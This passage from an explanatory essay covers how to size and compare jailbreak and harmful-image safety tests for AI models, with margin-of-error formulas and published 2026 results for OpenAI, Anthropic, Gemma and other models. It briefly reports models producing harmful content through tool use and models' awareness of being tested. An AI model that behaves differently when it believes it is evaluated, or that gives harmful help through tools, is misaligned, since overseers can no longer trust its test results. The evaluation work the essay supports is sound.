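An attack that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore describes a conversational jailbreak test that the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI also used attackers that were not involved in the model's training, which helps to distinguish general resistance from familiarity with particular attacks. The four-version test likewise needs to keep its test requests separate from its safety pairs.

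### How many requests are enough

Small tests can't detect small effects. For a rate p measured on n independent requests, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 275 requests and a rate of 61%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 275), or about 6 percentage points. If the comparison treats the two sets of responses as unrelated, the margin for the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, or about 8 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 requests per version. Even then, a true difference of 3 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 4,100 requests per version.

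Comparing the two effects of grounding is even harder because it involves four uncertain rates. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, blind pairs raised the safety rate by 6.9 points when combined with safety pairs and lowered it by 0.4 points on their own. These effects differ by 7.3 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test was too small to establish that blind pairs work better in combination than alone.

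Pairing the results makes better use of the same requests, because every version answers all of them. Let b be the number of requests on which only the first version gives a harmful response, and c the number on which only the second does:

difference = (b − c) / n

margin ≈ 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose b is 30 and c is 14 among 275 requests. The difference is 5.8 points, which is statistically significant because it exceeds the paired margin of 4.7 points. It would not be significant under the unpaired margin of 8 points. The paired margin is smaller because requests on which the two versions behave alike add no noise to the comparison.

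A measured rate of zero also needs an upper limit. If none of n attempts produces a harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.1% for 275 requests and 7.5% for 40. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test, not to ones an attacker invents later.

These margins also leave out the randomness of training. Two runs on the same pairs in a different order can produce models that behave differently, so testers should train each version several times and check that the differences between versions are larger than the differences between runs of the same version.

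### Published results for models in 2026

Published results for recent models come from finished products that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of grounding. They do show how often current models fail when a harmful request includes an image, and which parts of a full test their developers report.

OpenAI reports the share of responses that were safe when the text and image together formed a disallowed request. For the models released in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the models at that setting.

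| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Extremism | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Self-harm | 93.8% | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Erotic content | 100.0% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Sol's scores are slightly lower than its predecessor's in all four categories, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. It describes Luna's result on extremism as a minor regression of low statistical significance. OpenAI doesn't report the number of requests. By the unpaired formula, a fall from 98.2% to 95.0% would be significant with about 250 or more independent responses per model, so the extremism test was probably smaller than that. OpenAI also doesn't separate typographic images from ordinary photographs, or mention optimised images.

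GPT-6 Astra, released in September, generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on image inputs. Its score for hate fell, but not significantly. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones, but that comparison comes from general safety testing. The card's account of the image tests covers only disallowed requests, so it doesn't show whether Astra refuses innocent questions about alarming pictures. OpenAI says its models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show, and the same concern could apply to tests with obviously dangerous images.

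Anthropic also reports both high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models for Claude Opus 5, though these results are not specific to images. An earlier Anthropic finding suggests that good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to other settings. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, when the model operated software through a graphical interface, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only exchanges. The article attributes this to tool use, so images may not be the cause, but a question-and-answer test would have missed this misuse.

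Outside researchers have compared different companies' models on the same requests, though they haven't tested the newest models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured attack success with and without images.

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% | 19–20% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.5% | 35.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 60% | 50% |

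Adding an image barely changed the rate of harmful responses for three of the four models and lowered it for Pixtral Large. GPT-4o, the predecessor of GPT-5 in the study, had been more vulnerable to text. For these models and requests, the model mattered much more than whether the request included an image. Similar averages could still hide different weaknesses, because an image might make some requests more effective and others less.

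Each new version of a model needs its own test, as the results for Gemma show. Safety worsened in Gemma 3, the first generation to accept images. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* suggests that adding vision may have disrupted what the model had learned from text, but the study doesn't establish this. Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest attack success rate in the family, 12.3%. The rate was at or near zero in four categories of harm, but 52.8% for attacks asking for misinformation.
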